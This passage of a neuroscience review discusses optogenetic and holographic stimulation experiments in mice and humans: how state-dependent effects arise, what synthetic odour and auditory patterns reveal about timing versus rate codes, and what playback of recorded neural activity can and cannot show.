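Chen and colleagues found that stimulation produced neither the movement nor the learned pattern when the mice were not engaged in the task. Even in engaged mice, activity just before stimulation predicted how the motor cortex would respond on a given trial. An experimenter who tested only disengaged mice could have concluded that these neurons play no part in the press.

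In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state and sensory context*, Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024) found that stimulation could also help or harm performance depending on the circumstances. They trained 12 mice to lick when a small grating appeared, and varied its contrast. On half of the trials with a grating, they also stimulated about 20 V1 cells that preferred its orientation. The mice earned water only for detecting gratings, never for licking in response to stimulation alone.

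The experimenters divided each session into two sets of trials. In the "more engaged" set, the mice had larger pupils and less synchronised neurons just before each trial. In the other set, the mice still performed the task, but slightly less well.

Stimulation had a reliable effect only when the mice were more engaged. It then made them more likely to detect a faint grating of 2% contrast but less likely to detect one of 10% contrast. Detection therefore rose more gradually with contrast, over an average range of 25.4 percentage points instead of 7.5, although sessions varied a great deal. The contrast at which the mice detected about half of the gratings did not change.

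Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025), in *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, write that a perturbation can have opposite effects in different behavioural states. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, the mouse's engagement determined whether stimulation had an effect, and the contrast of the grating determined the effect's direction. Averaging over contrasts would have partly cancelled the benefit against the harm, and averaging over both levels of engagement would have diluted the remaining effect.

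The harm at higher contrast may have occurred because stimulating cells that prefer the grating also suppressed other cells with the same preference. Russell and colleagues found that this suppression grew stronger as contrast rose, which could have removed some of the signal that the added spikes were meant to strengthen. Stimulating the same 20 cells can therefore have opposite effects, depending on activity in the rest of the circuit.

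The effect of stimulating an ensemble can also depend on what the animal is already doing. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control ongoing actions at fine motor resolution*, mice pushed or pulled with one forelimb without moving it, using the same muscles in different patterns. The experimenters identified small ensembles in the striatum whose activity distinguished a push from a pull. Stimulating an ensemble changed the force only if that ensemble encoded the action the mouse was already performing.

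### Timing stimulation by ongoing activity

If the effect of stimulation depends on the state of the brain, experimenters can wait for a particular state before they stimulate. The striatum experiment in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* used the mouse's movement as the signal. The system began stimulating about 2 milliseconds after the force of a push or pull crossed a set level. In other trials, interleaved with these, the force crossed the same level but the system did not stimulate.

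Zhang and colleagues built a system that uses neural activity to control stimulation. Their software corrects each image for movement, extracts the cells' activity and sets up the stimulation in an average of 14.5 milliseconds, less than half the interval between images. It can do this for about 300 cells.

The experiment used seven mice that felt either smooth or rough sandpaper with their whiskers and reported which it was by licking one of two spouts. The experimenters used earlier recordings from the barrel cortex to build a decoder, a formula that predicts from the activity of many cells whether the mouse will choose correctly. On each trial, the decoder made its prediction about half a second before a sound cued the mouse to respond.

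On half of the trials in which the decoder predicted a mistake, the system activated cells that preferred the texture present, and on the other half it did nothing. On a third of the trials in which the decoder predicted a correct choice, the system activated cells that preferred the other texture. The trials without stimulation are essential because a mouse that seems about to make a mistake sometimes chooses correctly anyway, and an experimenter might otherwise credit the stimulation with those corrections.

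The stimulation shifted the population's activity in different directions depending on its state, but it did not change the mice's choices. This is possibly because signals about the choice are sparse in the barrel cortex and, as Zhang and colleagues note, hard to capture with a simple decoder, so the system may often have stimulated on the wrong trials. The stimulation also came after the mice had been touching the sandpaper for well over a second, and other areas may already have determined the choice by then. Zhang and colleagues suggest improving the decoder and trying the method in areas where activity diverges more clearly before different choices, such as the posterior parietal cortex and the secondary motor cortex.

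## Which features of an activity pattern does the brain read?

Activating an ensemble can show that its activity affects behaviour, but not which features of that activity matter. In the synthetic-pattern method, an animal first learns to recognise a pattern that the experimenter designs and imposes with light. The experimenter then changes one feature at a time, such as which units (cells or small groups of cells) are active, their order or their exact timing, and measures how far recognition falls. If replacing one unit with another halves recognition but delaying the original unit has no effect, the animal was relying on which unit was active rather than when it was active.

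The experimenter can then fit a model that predicts recognition from how well each changed pattern matches the template, which is the pattern the animal learned.

### Why natural stimuli cannot separate the features

Much of this work concerns smell. Each sensory neuron in the nose makes one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send their axons to the same few glomeruli, which are small clusters of nerve endings in the olfactory bulb. Each odour activates its own combination of glomeruli, one after another, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

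An experimenter cannot change just one feature of this pattern by changing the odour. According to *A primacy code for odor identity*, a weak odour activates only the most sensitive glomeruli, while a stronger odour also activates less sensitive ones. A stronger odour also reaches each glomerulus's threshold earlier in the sniff. Raising the concentration therefore changes which glomeruli respond, how many respond and when they respond. If a mouse then behaves differently, any of these changes could be the reason.

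The same problem arises with sounds, because playing a sound backwards changes both which neurons in the auditory cortex fire and the order in which they fire. In *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025) note that correlational studies have conflicting results on whether average firing rates contain enough information to explain how well animals tell sounds apart, or whether timing is needed too. They argue that separating rate from timing requires imposing activity directly.

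### Scoring a pattern against a template

The following example uses invented numbers. A mouse learns a pattern in which light falls on four spots of the olfactory bulb, A, B, C and D, at 0, 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds after the start of a sniff. The spots have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A spot earns its full weight if it lights up at the right time, loses 1% of that weight for each millisecond it is early or late, and earns nothing if it is missing. The score of a changed pattern is

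S = Σ wᵢ × max(0, 1 − |Δtᵢ| / 100)

where wᵢ is the weight of spot i and Δtᵢ is its timing error in milliseconds. The original pattern scores 1. Suppose the mouse reports the trained pattern on 90% of trials when S is 1 and on 10% when S is 0, with a straight line in between.

The brain might time each spot from the start of the sniff or from the first spot to light up. The two possibilities usually predict the same result, but not always:

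| Change to the pattern | Predicted recognition if timed from the sniff | Predicted recognition if timed from the first spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Replace A with a new spot | 58% | 58% |
| Replace D with a new spot | 82% | 82% |
| Delay D by 40 milliseconds | 87% | 87% |
| Delay the whole pattern by 40 milliseconds | 58% | 90% |

In a real experiment, the weights and the tolerance for timing errors are unknown, so the experimenter measures recognition of many changed patterns and looks for the values that best predict it. If equal weights of 0.25 predict recognition just as well, the early spots have no special importance. If the best tolerance is far longer than the pattern, timing hardly matters. The experimenter should then test the model on patterns not used in the fitting.

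This model assumes that each spot contributes separately. Replacing A lowers performance by 32 percentage points and replacing D lowers it by 8, so replacing both should lower it by 40. If the actual drop is very different, the brain may be using combinations of spots, such as "A before B", that a simple sum leaves out.

### A synthetic odour

Chong, Rinberg and colleagues (2020) used this approach in mice whose olfactory sensory neurons contained an opsin. They lit six spots on the olfactory bulb in a fixed order, a simplified version of the sequence a real odour might produce. According to Science News' *How to make a mouse smell a smell that doesn’t actually exist*, each spot might have included one to three glomeruli, and the mice licked one of two spouts to report the artificial odour. NYU Langone Health explains that because the signal was artificial, the researchers could change its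 timing and order and see which changes mattered most.

Replacing the glomeruli at the start of the sequence impaired recognition the most. Scientific American's *The Brain Interprets Smell like the Notes of a Song* reports that recognition fell by 30% when the researchers changed the first glomerulus, but by only 5% when they changed the last. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2021) report in *Olfactory Optogenetics* that changing when a group of cells became active relative to the others also changed the mice's responses.

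Both replacements changed one spot out of six, so they should have done equal harm if the brain only counted how many spots matched the template. To explain the difference, a template model would need to give the early spots more weight, as in the invented example. Venkatesh Murthy, a Harvard neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that researchers already knew that glomerular patterns are related to smell, but not whether higher brain areas read these patterns or how much the order matters. In Murthy's view, the experiment showed that timing matters and that the earliest neurons matter most.

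This agrees with the primacy hypothesis, which holds that the brain identifies an odour from the first glomeruli to respond. Such a code would help an animal recognise an odour at different strengths, because the most sensitive glomeruli would tend to respond first whether the odour is weak or strong. The brain could ignore the additional glomeruli that a strong odour activates later.

The mice might also have decided before the sequence finished. If a mouse usually decides after the fourth spot, changing the sixth will have little effect on its choice, even if its brain could have used that spot given more time. The early spots would still matter most for the decision, but the weights would partly reflect how quickly mice decide. Changing how long the mice must wait before responding would help to test this.

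Nobody knows what the artificial odour smelled like. Rinberg says in Scientific American that the researchers have no idea whether the mice smelled an apple or an orange, or whether the smell was pleasant, although the article's subheading claims that the sequence can evoke the smell of an apple instead of a pear. The researchers measured whether a mouse treated a changed pattern as the one it had learned. A 30% fall in recognition might mean that the mouse smelled something quite different, or that it was less sure about a similar smell.

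### Differences of 13 milliseconds

*Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System* (Rebello, McTavish and colleagues, 2014) measured how small a timing difference mice can detect. The researchers put the opsin in the mitral and tufted cells, which carry signals out of the olfactory bulb. Chong and colleagues instead stimulated the bulb's input, which the bulb's circuits process before passing it on. That processing matters because mice use rapid interactions between cells in the bulb to tell odours apart, according to NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Improve Understanding of How Smells Are Processed*. Stimulating the output cells therefore shows more directly whether later areas can use the timing of the bulb's output.

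The mice had to distinguish two patterns made from the same eight spots. In one pattern, all eight spots lit up together. In the other, the back four lit up later than the front four. Each spot stayed on for the same length of time in both patterns, so the total amount of light was equal. The mice got water for licking after the delayed pattern and salty water for licking after the other.

At first, the experimenters showed one pattern per trial without timing it to the sniff. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, four mice reached 87% correct. When the experimenters shortened the delay, the mice stayed above 75% correct down to 150 milliseconds and still did better than chance at 50 milliseconds. Mice without the opsin never did better than chance, so the trained mice were not simply seeing the light.

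In the next version, the pattern began about 10 milliseconds after every sniff. The threshold fell to 13 milliseconds, at which the mice averaged 77% correct. They did slightly better than chance even at 7 milliseconds. Lighting the back spots before the front ones gave similar results.

The new version repeated the pattern, tied it to the sniff and shortened each spot from 250 to 100 milliseconds, so it is unclear which change helped. A rough calculation suggests that repetition alone was not enough. If each presentation gives an independent, equally noisy estimate of the delay, averaging n of them lowers the threshold by a factor of √n. Lowering it from 150 to 13 milliseconds would then take about 130 presentations, probably far more than the number of sniffs a mouse takes in one trial.

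The mice might also have noticed how long the whole pattern lasted, since a 13-millisecond delay extended it from 100 to 113 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which mice could detect a 10-millisecond difference in how long light shone on their sensory neurons. Rebello and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that in a further test, which replayed a recorded response to an odour, mice could tell a changing pattern from a static one of the same duration. This shows that mice can use relative timing, but not that they can do so when the difference is only 13 milliseconds.

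In two of the mice, the experimenters also varied the time between the sniff and the replayed pattern by up to 50 milliseconds. This did not worsen the mice's performance, which is what we would expect if the brain can time the spots relative to one another. Other experiments have shown that mice can also detect when activity begins relative to a sniff, to within about 10 milliseconds. Rebello and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain can use both the sniff and the earliest active cells as timing references.

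### Synchrony among fewer than 20 neurons

A projector lights many cells at once, so it cannot show how few spikes are enough. Gill and colleagues (2020) used three-dimensional holographic stimulation to control selected cells in the olfactory bulb. *Probing Olfaction in Space and Time* (2020), a commentary on their paper, explains that this let them separate the effects of spike timing and spike rate on whether mice detected the stimulation.

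Zhu and colleagues varied the number of active mitral and tufted cells, how closely the cells' spikes coincided, and when the spikes came after the start of a sniff. They report that mice could detect a single synchronous spike in each of fewer than 20 of these cells. Synchrony affected detection more than the timing of the spikes within the sniff did.

This is fewer than 20 added spikes, whereas Dalgleish and colleagues' mice needed roughly 140 in the barrel cortex. The two experiments differ in brain area, cell type and training, so the gap does not measure the effect of synchrony alone.

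Synchronous spikes could be easier to detect because neurons add up inputs that arrive close together. Suppose a downstream cell adds its inputs over 10 milliseconds and needs eight spikes in that time to fire. Fifteen spikes that arrive together will make it fire. If the same 15 spikes are spread evenly over 100 milliseconds, the cell never receives more than two within 10 milliseconds, so it doesn't fire.

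Gill and colleagues' mice had to detect that something had happened, which is a simpler task than recognising a particular pattern, as Chong and colleagues' mice had to do. Synchrony could make activity more noticeable without helping to identify an odour.

### Time against place in the auditory cortex

Bagur and colleagues tested whether mice can use the timing of activity in the auditory cortex when average firing rates are uninformative. They compared a temporal code, based on when neurons fire, with what they call a spatial code, based on which neurons fire and how much on average. The neurons in a spatial code need not form a map.

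They projected spots of light onto the auditory cortex of mice whose excitatory neurons contained an opsin, and set the brightness so that the neurons fired at rates similar to those that sounds evoke. Each mouse learned to lick after one pattern and not after another, and received electrical stimulation of a reward pathway in the brain for correct licks. One group of mice learned the two rhythm tasks below, and another group learned the other two tasks.

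| Task | The two patterns | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm alone | Nine 50-millisecond pulses or three 149-millisecond pulses on one spot | Timing | No mouse had learned it after 2,500 trials |
| Rhythm and rate | Nine 50-millisecond pulses or three 17-millisecond pulses on one spot | Timing and average firing rate | Mice learned it quickly |
| Order | Spot A then spot B, or B then A | Timing | No mouse had learned it after 2,500 trials |
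| Place | Spot A or spot B | Which neurons fired | Mice took about 700 trials on average to reach 70% correct |

In the first task, every pattern delivered the same total of about 448 milliseconds of light. The experimenters recorded 344 neurons in other mice to check that the patterns differed as intended. A decoder that used activity in 10-millisecond steps could easily distinguish the patterns in all four tasks. A decoder that used only average firing rates could barely distinguish the two rhythms in the first task and could not distinguish the two orders. The cortex therefore contained enough information about timing to solve the tasks, but the mice did not learn to use it.

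Some mice continued for up to 6,000 trials. Two of the seven in the order task reached about 60% correct, slightly above chance, and none learned the rhythm task. In an earlier study with the same procedure, mice learned even difficult sounds in fewer than 2,500 trials. The mice that failed the timing tasks could learn the control tasks, so poor motivation does not explain the failure. Imperfect matching of the average rates does not explain it either, because any leftover difference would have made the timing tasks easier.

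The result applies to patterns that unfold over hundreds of milliseconds in large groups of neurons. It does not rule out a code based on the fine timing of individual spikes, which the projector could not control. In the order task, Bagur and colleagues started the second spot only after the first had ended, to limit interactions between the two groups of neurons. If the groups' activity overlapped, whichever group fired first might suppress the other, and the two orders would then produce different average rates.

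Such interactions may explain an apparently conflicting result. Yang and colleagues found that rats can distinguish intervals between electrical pulses at two sites in the auditory cortex when those intervals differ by a few milliseconds. Bagur and colleagues suggest that cortical circuits turned these short intervals into differences in which neurons fired, and that later areas read those differences.

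Something similar happens in smell. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which varying the relative timing of two spots of light on the olfactory bulb changed the firing rates of neurons in the piriform cortex, one of the areas that receive the bulb's output. Rebello and colleagues' mice could therefore have detected a 13-millisecond delay even if the areas that control licking respond only to firing rates. One area can read a feature of the activity, such as timing, and pass the information on in another form, such as firing rate.

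Bagur and colleagues found signs of this conversion with real sounds. They recorded responses to 140 sounds in the auditory midbrain, thalamus and cortex. A frequency sweep and its time-reversed version evoked nearly identical patterns of average firing rates in the midbrain and thalamus, with correlations above 0.9. In the cortex, the correlation fell to 0.74. A simulated learner that ignored timing learned to distinguish such sweeps about three times faster from the cortical patterns than from the thalamic ones. This fits earlier findings that mice need the auditory cortex to learn quickly about sounds that differ in timing, but not about pure tones.

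Bagur and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to sort sounds into categories, and the deeper layers of these networks developed a similar conversion. A network trained only to compress sounds and remove noise did not. The need to categorize sounds may therefore be one reason for the conversion.

### Illusory touch

In the olfactory and auditory experiments, mice learned to respond to artificial patterns. O'Connor and colleagues (2013) instead used light to imitate a real touch, in mice that judged the location of an object with their whiskers. The researchers stimulated neurons in layer 4, which receives much of the cortex's sensory input. These neurons were all in a single barrel, the patch of cortex that serves one whisker. The researchers timed the light to the whisker's movement, so that the neurons could fire when the whisker would have touched an object.

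The mice behaved as though there were an object at a particular location. The experimenters then scrambled the timing of the spikes over a cycle of whisker movement, which lasts tens of milliseconds. The illusion persisted, so the mice did not need to match each spike to the whisker's position at that instant. Reducing the activity in this area also biased their behaviour. Both results fit a code in which the number of spikes indicates an object at a given location.

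As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect depended on the animal's state. The illusion occurred only while the mouse was moving its whiskers and expecting to touch something, and only when the experimenters stimulated the relevant barrel.

In *Neural coding in barrel cortex during whisker-guided locomotion*, Sofroniew, Vlasov and colleagues (2015) obtained a related result in mice that followed virtual walls with their whiskers. When they replaced contact with a wall by stimulating layer 4 in response to the mouse's behaviour, the mice moved much as they did when tracking a real wall.

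### What the brain can use and what it does use

An animal may learn to use a feature of an artificial pattern that it ignores in natural activity, just as people can learn to read Morse code from a flashing lamp although they do not normally recognise letters by their rhythm. In Rebello and colleagues' task, mice could tell the two patterns apart only by their timing. They took about a week to learn to do so, compared with one to three days for two real odours. The training may have taught them to use a difference that they would otherwise have ignored, as it may have in Dalgleish and colleagues' detection task.

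Chong and colleagues' result is less open to this objection. According to Scientific American, the mice learned to distinguish their pattern from the activation of other glomeruli, which they could do without favouring the early spots. Their greater reliance on those spots may therefore reflect how the olfactory system already works. But the training rewarded the mice for recognising a fixed sequence, and they may have learned that its first few spots were enough.

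A failure to learn can be more informative than a success. If the brain already used the order of slow activity in the auditory cortex to identify sounds, we would expect mice to learn Bagur and colleagues' order task fairly easily. They did not learn it, which is evidence that downstream areas do not normally rely on this feature. This evidence depends on whether those areas can recognise the feature in the artificial pattern. Two large groups of neurons firing in turn may be too unlike the activity evoked by any real sound, even though their average firing rates were realistic.

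Experiments with natural stimuli can test whether the brain actually uses a feature. Zhu and colleagues describe how Rinberg's group tested the primacy hypothesis by activating the sensory neurons with light to mask part of an odour response. Such a mask can leave the first moments of the response intact while obscuring the rest. The experiment showed that mice can base their judgements on the earliest activity. Masking a real odour is closer to natural smelling than presenting a synthetic one, but the sudden burst of activity may have encouraged the mice to rely on the activity before it.

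Recordings can show whether natural responses contain a given feature. *Perceptual constancy for an odor is acquired through changes in primary sensory* compares responses to one odour at concentrations that produce a weak percept and a strong one. For the weak percept, the glomerulus that best predicted the percept was the first to respond, as the primacy hypothesis predicts. For the strong percept, other glomeruli responded before it, and its own response, which had been sustained, faded almost completely. A brain that always relied on the first glomerulus to respond would therefore rely on different glomeruli at different concentrations. Because these are recordings, they do not show which glomeruli the mice relied on.

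Another way to avoid teaching the animal a new code is to train it only on a natural stimulus and then substitute an artificial pattern, much as O'Connor and colleagues did. But even a crude pattern can produce the right response in such a test. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* describes mice that had learned to report which side's whiskers had moved. The experimenters then used light to activate many neurons in the barrel cortex together. To measure how often the mice mistook the light for whisker movement, they took the probability of a report for the side the lit cortex serves and subtracted the probability of a report for the other side. This difference rose from 0.02 without light to 0.23 at 30 milliwatts.

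The light produced the lick that matched each mouse's training, whether the mouse had learned to lick on the same side as the whisker movement or on the opposite side, so it did not simply trigger a lick in a fixed direction. But so many neurons firing at once is not a plausible natural code for touch. The result shows that an unnatural pattern can produce a whisker report, but it does not show which features of the natural pattern normally do. To find those features, an experimenter has to vary the artificial pattern, as O'Connor and colleagues did when they scrambled its timing.

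Adesnik and Abdeladim propose doing this in the visual cortex with single-cell precision. The experimenter would first drive a fixed number of spikes in chosen cells, enough to produce the correct response in a visual task, and then rearrange the same spikes to make the cells more or less synchronous without changing any cell's firing rate. If performance does not change, synchrony is probably unimportant for that task. The experimenter could also change how strongly the cells' firing rates vary together from trial to trial. Theorists disagree about whether these shared variations help perception, harm it, or make no difference.

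Starting from natural spike times requires recording them, and calcium indicators are too slow for that. Adesnik and Abdeladim suggest imaging the cells' voltage instead, although in 2021 two-photon voltage imaging covered only very small areas. Bagur and colleagues say that holographic stimulation does not yet reach enough neurons for mice to learn imposed patterns directly, but this may be too pessimistic, since some of Marshel and colleagues' mice eventually learned to distinguish random ensembles. Even if mice can learn imposed patterns directly, the rearranged spikes would better test natural vision in mice that had learned the task with real images and were not rewarded for responding to the stimulation.

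## What happens when recorded activity is played back?

In playback, experimenters record a circuit's activity and later impose the same pattern on the same circuit. Animals may have to learn to use synthetic patterns, and playback avoids this problem. Because the recorded pattern occurred naturally, experimenters also do not have to guess which cells and rates belong together. But no experiment restores every feature of the original activity, so what a result means depends on which features the experiment restored.

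### Four grades of playback

Suppose an experimenter records two cells, A and B, each time a mouse sees a vertical grating for one second. On half of the trials, A fires 12 spikes and B fires 4. On the other half, A fires 4 and B fires 12. The experimenter could play this activity back in four ways:

- Same-cells playback makes A and B fire, for example by giving each of them ten pulses of light.
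- Rate playback gives each cell its average number of spikes, which is 8.
- Spike-time playback also makes each cell fire at the moments when it usually fires.
- Single-trial playback copies one trial, such as one with 12 spikes from A and 4 from B, with every spike at its recorded time.

In this example, A and B never both fired 8 spikes on the same trial, so playing back their average rates would produce an off-manifold state. Only single-trial playback keeps one cell quiet when the other is active.

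| What playback restores | What it can test | Comparison that isolates this feature |
|---|---|---|
| The same cells | Whether the effect depends on which cells fire | An equal number of other cells that respond equally well to the light |
| Their rates | Whether it depends on how the spikes are divided among the cells | The same cells and total number of spikes, with the rates shuffled among cells |
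| Their spike times | Whether it depends on when the cells fire | The same cells and rates, with the spike times shuffled |
| A single trial | Whether it depends on how the cells vary together | Each cell's spikes taken from a different trial with the same stimulus |

When experimenters shuffle spike times by moving each cell's spikes independently, they disrupt both the synchrony between cells and the spikes' timing relative to the stimulus. Moving all the cells' spikes by the same amount changes only their timing relative to the stimulus.

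A shuffled pattern, like a random ensemble, may fail only because it is unnatural. Playing back a natural pattern from another condition, such as a horizontal grating, avoids much of this problem. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* used this kind of comparison, alternating between cells that predicted a push and cells that predicted a pull.

Even if playback can produce a behaviour by activating the same cells without their natural firing rates or timing, the brain may still use those rates and timing, because the rest of the circuit can restore them. For example, Chen and colleagues' synchronous pulse led the motor cortex to produce much of its usual activity pattern for a lever press.

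Some researchers use "playback" more loosely. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) uses "optoplayback" to mean playing back running speed as light, which doesn't reproduce the structured neural patterns of real movement.

### Reactivating the cells of a memory

An experimenter can reactivate roughly the same cells without recording them individually. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) used mice in which a drug starts a tagging period. Neurons that are strongly active during this period begin to make an opsin.

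The mice learned to avoid part of an arena where they received shocks, but walked freely around a similar, neutral arena. The experimenters tagged cells in seven mice during avoidance. Two weeks later, they put these mice in the neutral arena and delivered 4 or 10 pulses of light per second to CA1, a region of the hippocampus. The mice tended to avoid the area that corresponded to the shock zone. Each mouse also moved away in a direction similar to the one it had usually taken in training.

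Six mice with cells tagged in the neutral arena did not avoid the area, so activating tagged cells was not enough to cause avoidance. Four mice without the opsin did not avoid it either, which rules out an effect of the light alone.

This is a rough form of same-cells playback, because the tagging captured only some of the active cells and the light imposed an artificial rhythm. The network's activity did not simply follow this rhythm. In mice running on a track, the light raised the firing of 22% of tagged cells and 19% of untagged ones, and place cells kept firing at their usual locations. Jou and colleagues conclude that the stimulation evoked patterns already stored in the network. However, they recorded only from mice that were running on the track or had their heads fixed, so the recordings do not show what the network did during the avoidance test.

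### Recognising imposed activity with a visual decoder

Experimenters can also test playback without measuring behaviour, by training a decoder on natural responses and then testing it on the activity that stimulation evokes. Abdeladim and colleagues did this with their mesoscope. They showed mice gratings at four orientations and trained a decoder to identify the orientation from activity across several visual areas. Then, with no grating on the screen, they stimulated groups of V1 cells that preferred the same orientation, giving each cell ten 10-millisecond pulses at 16 per second. Because the decoder was trained only on visual responses, it could not have learned to recognise peculiarities of the stimulation.

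Over 11 sessions, the decoder assigned 31.6% of the stimulation trials to the orientation that the driven cells preferred, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper also reports 22.8% for non-matching orientations, which is the remaining trials divided among the other three orientations and therefore not a separate control.

Some of this success came from the experiment's design, because the decoder could use the driven cells and the experimenters had chosen those cells for their preference. When the decoder used only areas outside V1, it was correct on 27.1% of trials, about two percentage points above chance. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it shows only a faint resemblance to a visual response.

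Decoders identified imposed patterns from activity in other areas much more accurately when they did not rely on visual responses. In a separate test, Abdeladim and colleagues activated two different patterns of 3 to 20 cells in area LM and trained a decoder on the activity that followed. Using only cells outside LM, the decoder identified the pattern on 65% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The imposed patterns therefore had distinct effects outside LM, but this does not show that those effects resembled the effects of seeing something.

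The grating experiment was same-cells playback. The uniform pulses, or the unchosen cells that the light also recruited, could have weakened the resemblance.

### Driving cells that respond to illusory contours

In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) found a stronger resemblance within V1. They studied illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image has none. For example, three notched black circles can look as though a white triangle is lying on top of them.

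The researchers showed mice two images in which separate shapes suggested a diagonal bar. They then joined the top half of each image to the bottom half of the other, which kept the shapes but removed the illusory bar. In layer 2/3 of V1, about 4% of cells responded to one of the illusory bars but to neither of the recombined images. These "IC-encoders" responded to the arrangement as a whole, while other cells, called "segment responders", responded to the individual shapes.

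In 24 sessions with four mice, Shin and colleagues stimulated each type of cell with no image on the screen. They gave every target ten pulses over one second at the same power. On average, 14 to 16 cells in each ensemble responded. A decoder trained on responses to the four images then classified the activity of V1 cells more than 50 micrometres from any target. In another 11 sessions with two mice, they used the mesoscope to repeat the test in higher visual areas.

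| Cells driven in V1 | Cells the decoder used | Median share of trials assigned to the matching illusory bar (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| IC-encoders | Undriven cells in V1 | 37.2% |
| Segment responders | Undriven cells in V1 | 22.8% |
| IC-encoders | Higher visual areas | 27.5% |
| Segment responders | Higher visual areas | 27.8% |

The experimenters targeted nearly every IC-encoder they could see, so the decoder's success in V1 depended on other kinds of cells. The decoder scored 40% on average when they stimulated IC-encoders, and only 48% on real images it had not been trained on. Stimulation therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that real images did.

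Shin and colleagues also drove segment responders, cells that responded to one of the recombined images but to neither illusory bar. These cells were as numerous and selective as the IC-encoders, but driving them was much less effective at evoking the rest of their own image's pattern. Neither the amount of added activity nor the cells' selectivity is therefore enough to explain the IC-encoders' stronger effect.

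The results in higher areas are less convincing. Shin and colleagues conclude that segment responders evoke the illusory-bar pattern in these areas and IC-encoders do not, because only the result for segment responders differed significantly from chance. But the two medians are almost the same, and the tests included 22 ensembles of segment responders but only 11 of IC-encoders. A larger experiment might show no difference between the two groups.

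This was also same-cells playback. It shows that a few cells can evoke part of a natural pattern in their neighbours, but not that the mice saw a bar, because the test did not measure behaviour. Marshel and colleagues did measure behaviour, but they had first trained most of their mice with stimulation.

The number of cells driven may also matter. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) describes driving V1 cells that share an orientation preference, with no image shown. The rest of the network either completed the pattern or suppressed it, depending on how many cells were driven. Playing back only part of a recorded ensemble could therefore have the opposite effect from playing back all of it.

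### Patterned stimulation of the human hippocampus

The best-known claim of playback in people comes from a memory prosthesis that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), the participants were eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus during a memory task, built a model from the trials with correct answers, and used it to stimulate the hippocampus. Performance rose by 37% when patients had to remember an image briefly, and by 35% when they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later. These are relative increases, so a 37% increase could mean going from 60% correct to 82%.

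According to a later paper from the same group, the model continuously used activity in one hippocampal region, CA3, to predict the firing of another, CA1, and the electrodes stimulated CA1 to match the prediction. The model did not copy an earlier trial, although the medical centre describes the memory code as "played back". It also did not represent which image the patient was seeing.

Random stimulation did not improve memory. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that model-derived patterns work significantly better than random patterns of equal strength and frequency. This suggests that both the arrangement of the pulses and the amount of stimulation matter.

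In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022), Roeder, Riley and colleagues reported on 25 patients. Some received patterns from the 2018 model, some received fixed patterns for categories of image, and a few received both. The 11 patients with no history of head injury later recognised 81.1% of images after model-derived stimulation, 71.9% after random or wrong-category stimulation, and 70.6% after none. In the seven patients with a serious head injury, the figures were 80.5%, 60.2% and 70.6%. The analysis left out images of buildings because the category-based stimulation had always impaired memory for them, and this omission makes that stimulation look more effective.

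The category patterns come closer to playback. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested them separately in 14 patients in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Twelve of these patients were also in the 2022 paper, so the two sets of results are not independent.

The researchers first recorded from each patient's hippocampus while the patient looked at animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each category, they used a model to extract a four-second pattern and remove the parts it shared with other categories. In a later session, the electrodes delivered one of these patterns while the patient looked at a new image. About 15 to 75 minutes later, the patient tried to recognise the image. The researchers compared performance with and without stimulation for 67 combinations of patient and category.

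| Pattern delivered | Combinations with a significant improvement | Combinations with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|
| From the same category as the image | 9 | 5 |
| From a different category | 7 | 9 |

If a category's pattern carries information about that category, it should help more than the wrong pattern. The results tend in this direction, but each combination had only about seven trials with the matching pattern. Roeder and colleagues estimate their statistical power at about 10%, so they would usually miss a real effect. Testing 67 combinations at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about three significant results by chance. Across all categories, three patients improved overall with the matching patterns and four got worse.

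The evidence is somewhat stronger for the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. They accounted for all nine improvements with matching patterns and only two of the declines. With the wrong patterns, they had equal numbers of improvements and declines. Random stimulation lowered performance in all five patients who received it. Even so, the 2024 paper concludes that the patterns were less specific to their categories than intended.

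None of these human studies restored the firing of particular cells. The category patterns specified when to send a pulse through each electrode, and one pulse can affect many nearby cells. This method resembles spike-time playback, but the pulses are assigned to electrodes instead of cells, and their timing comes from a model's output instead of recorded spikes.

An experiment in rats also suggests that the exact cells may not matter. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), stimulating with patterns derived from one rat's hippocampus improved working memory in other rats. The electrodes could not have reached the same cells in a different brain, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a timing pattern that rats share or a more general effect of the stimulation.

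### What is still missing from playback

Calcium imaging is too slow to record spike times precisely enough to play them back. Shin and colleagues imaged each cell once every 130 milliseconds, so they could not tell which of two cells fired first if the spikes were 20 milliseconds apart. Electrodes can record spike times, but the experimenter then has to find the same cells under the microscope to stimulate them.

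Playback also reaches only a small part of a circuit. In Shin and colleagues' V1 experiment, about 18% of the intended targets did not match a cell, and some of the remaining cells did not respond. The 14 to 16 cells that responded made up less than 1% of the roughly 2,000 cells in view.

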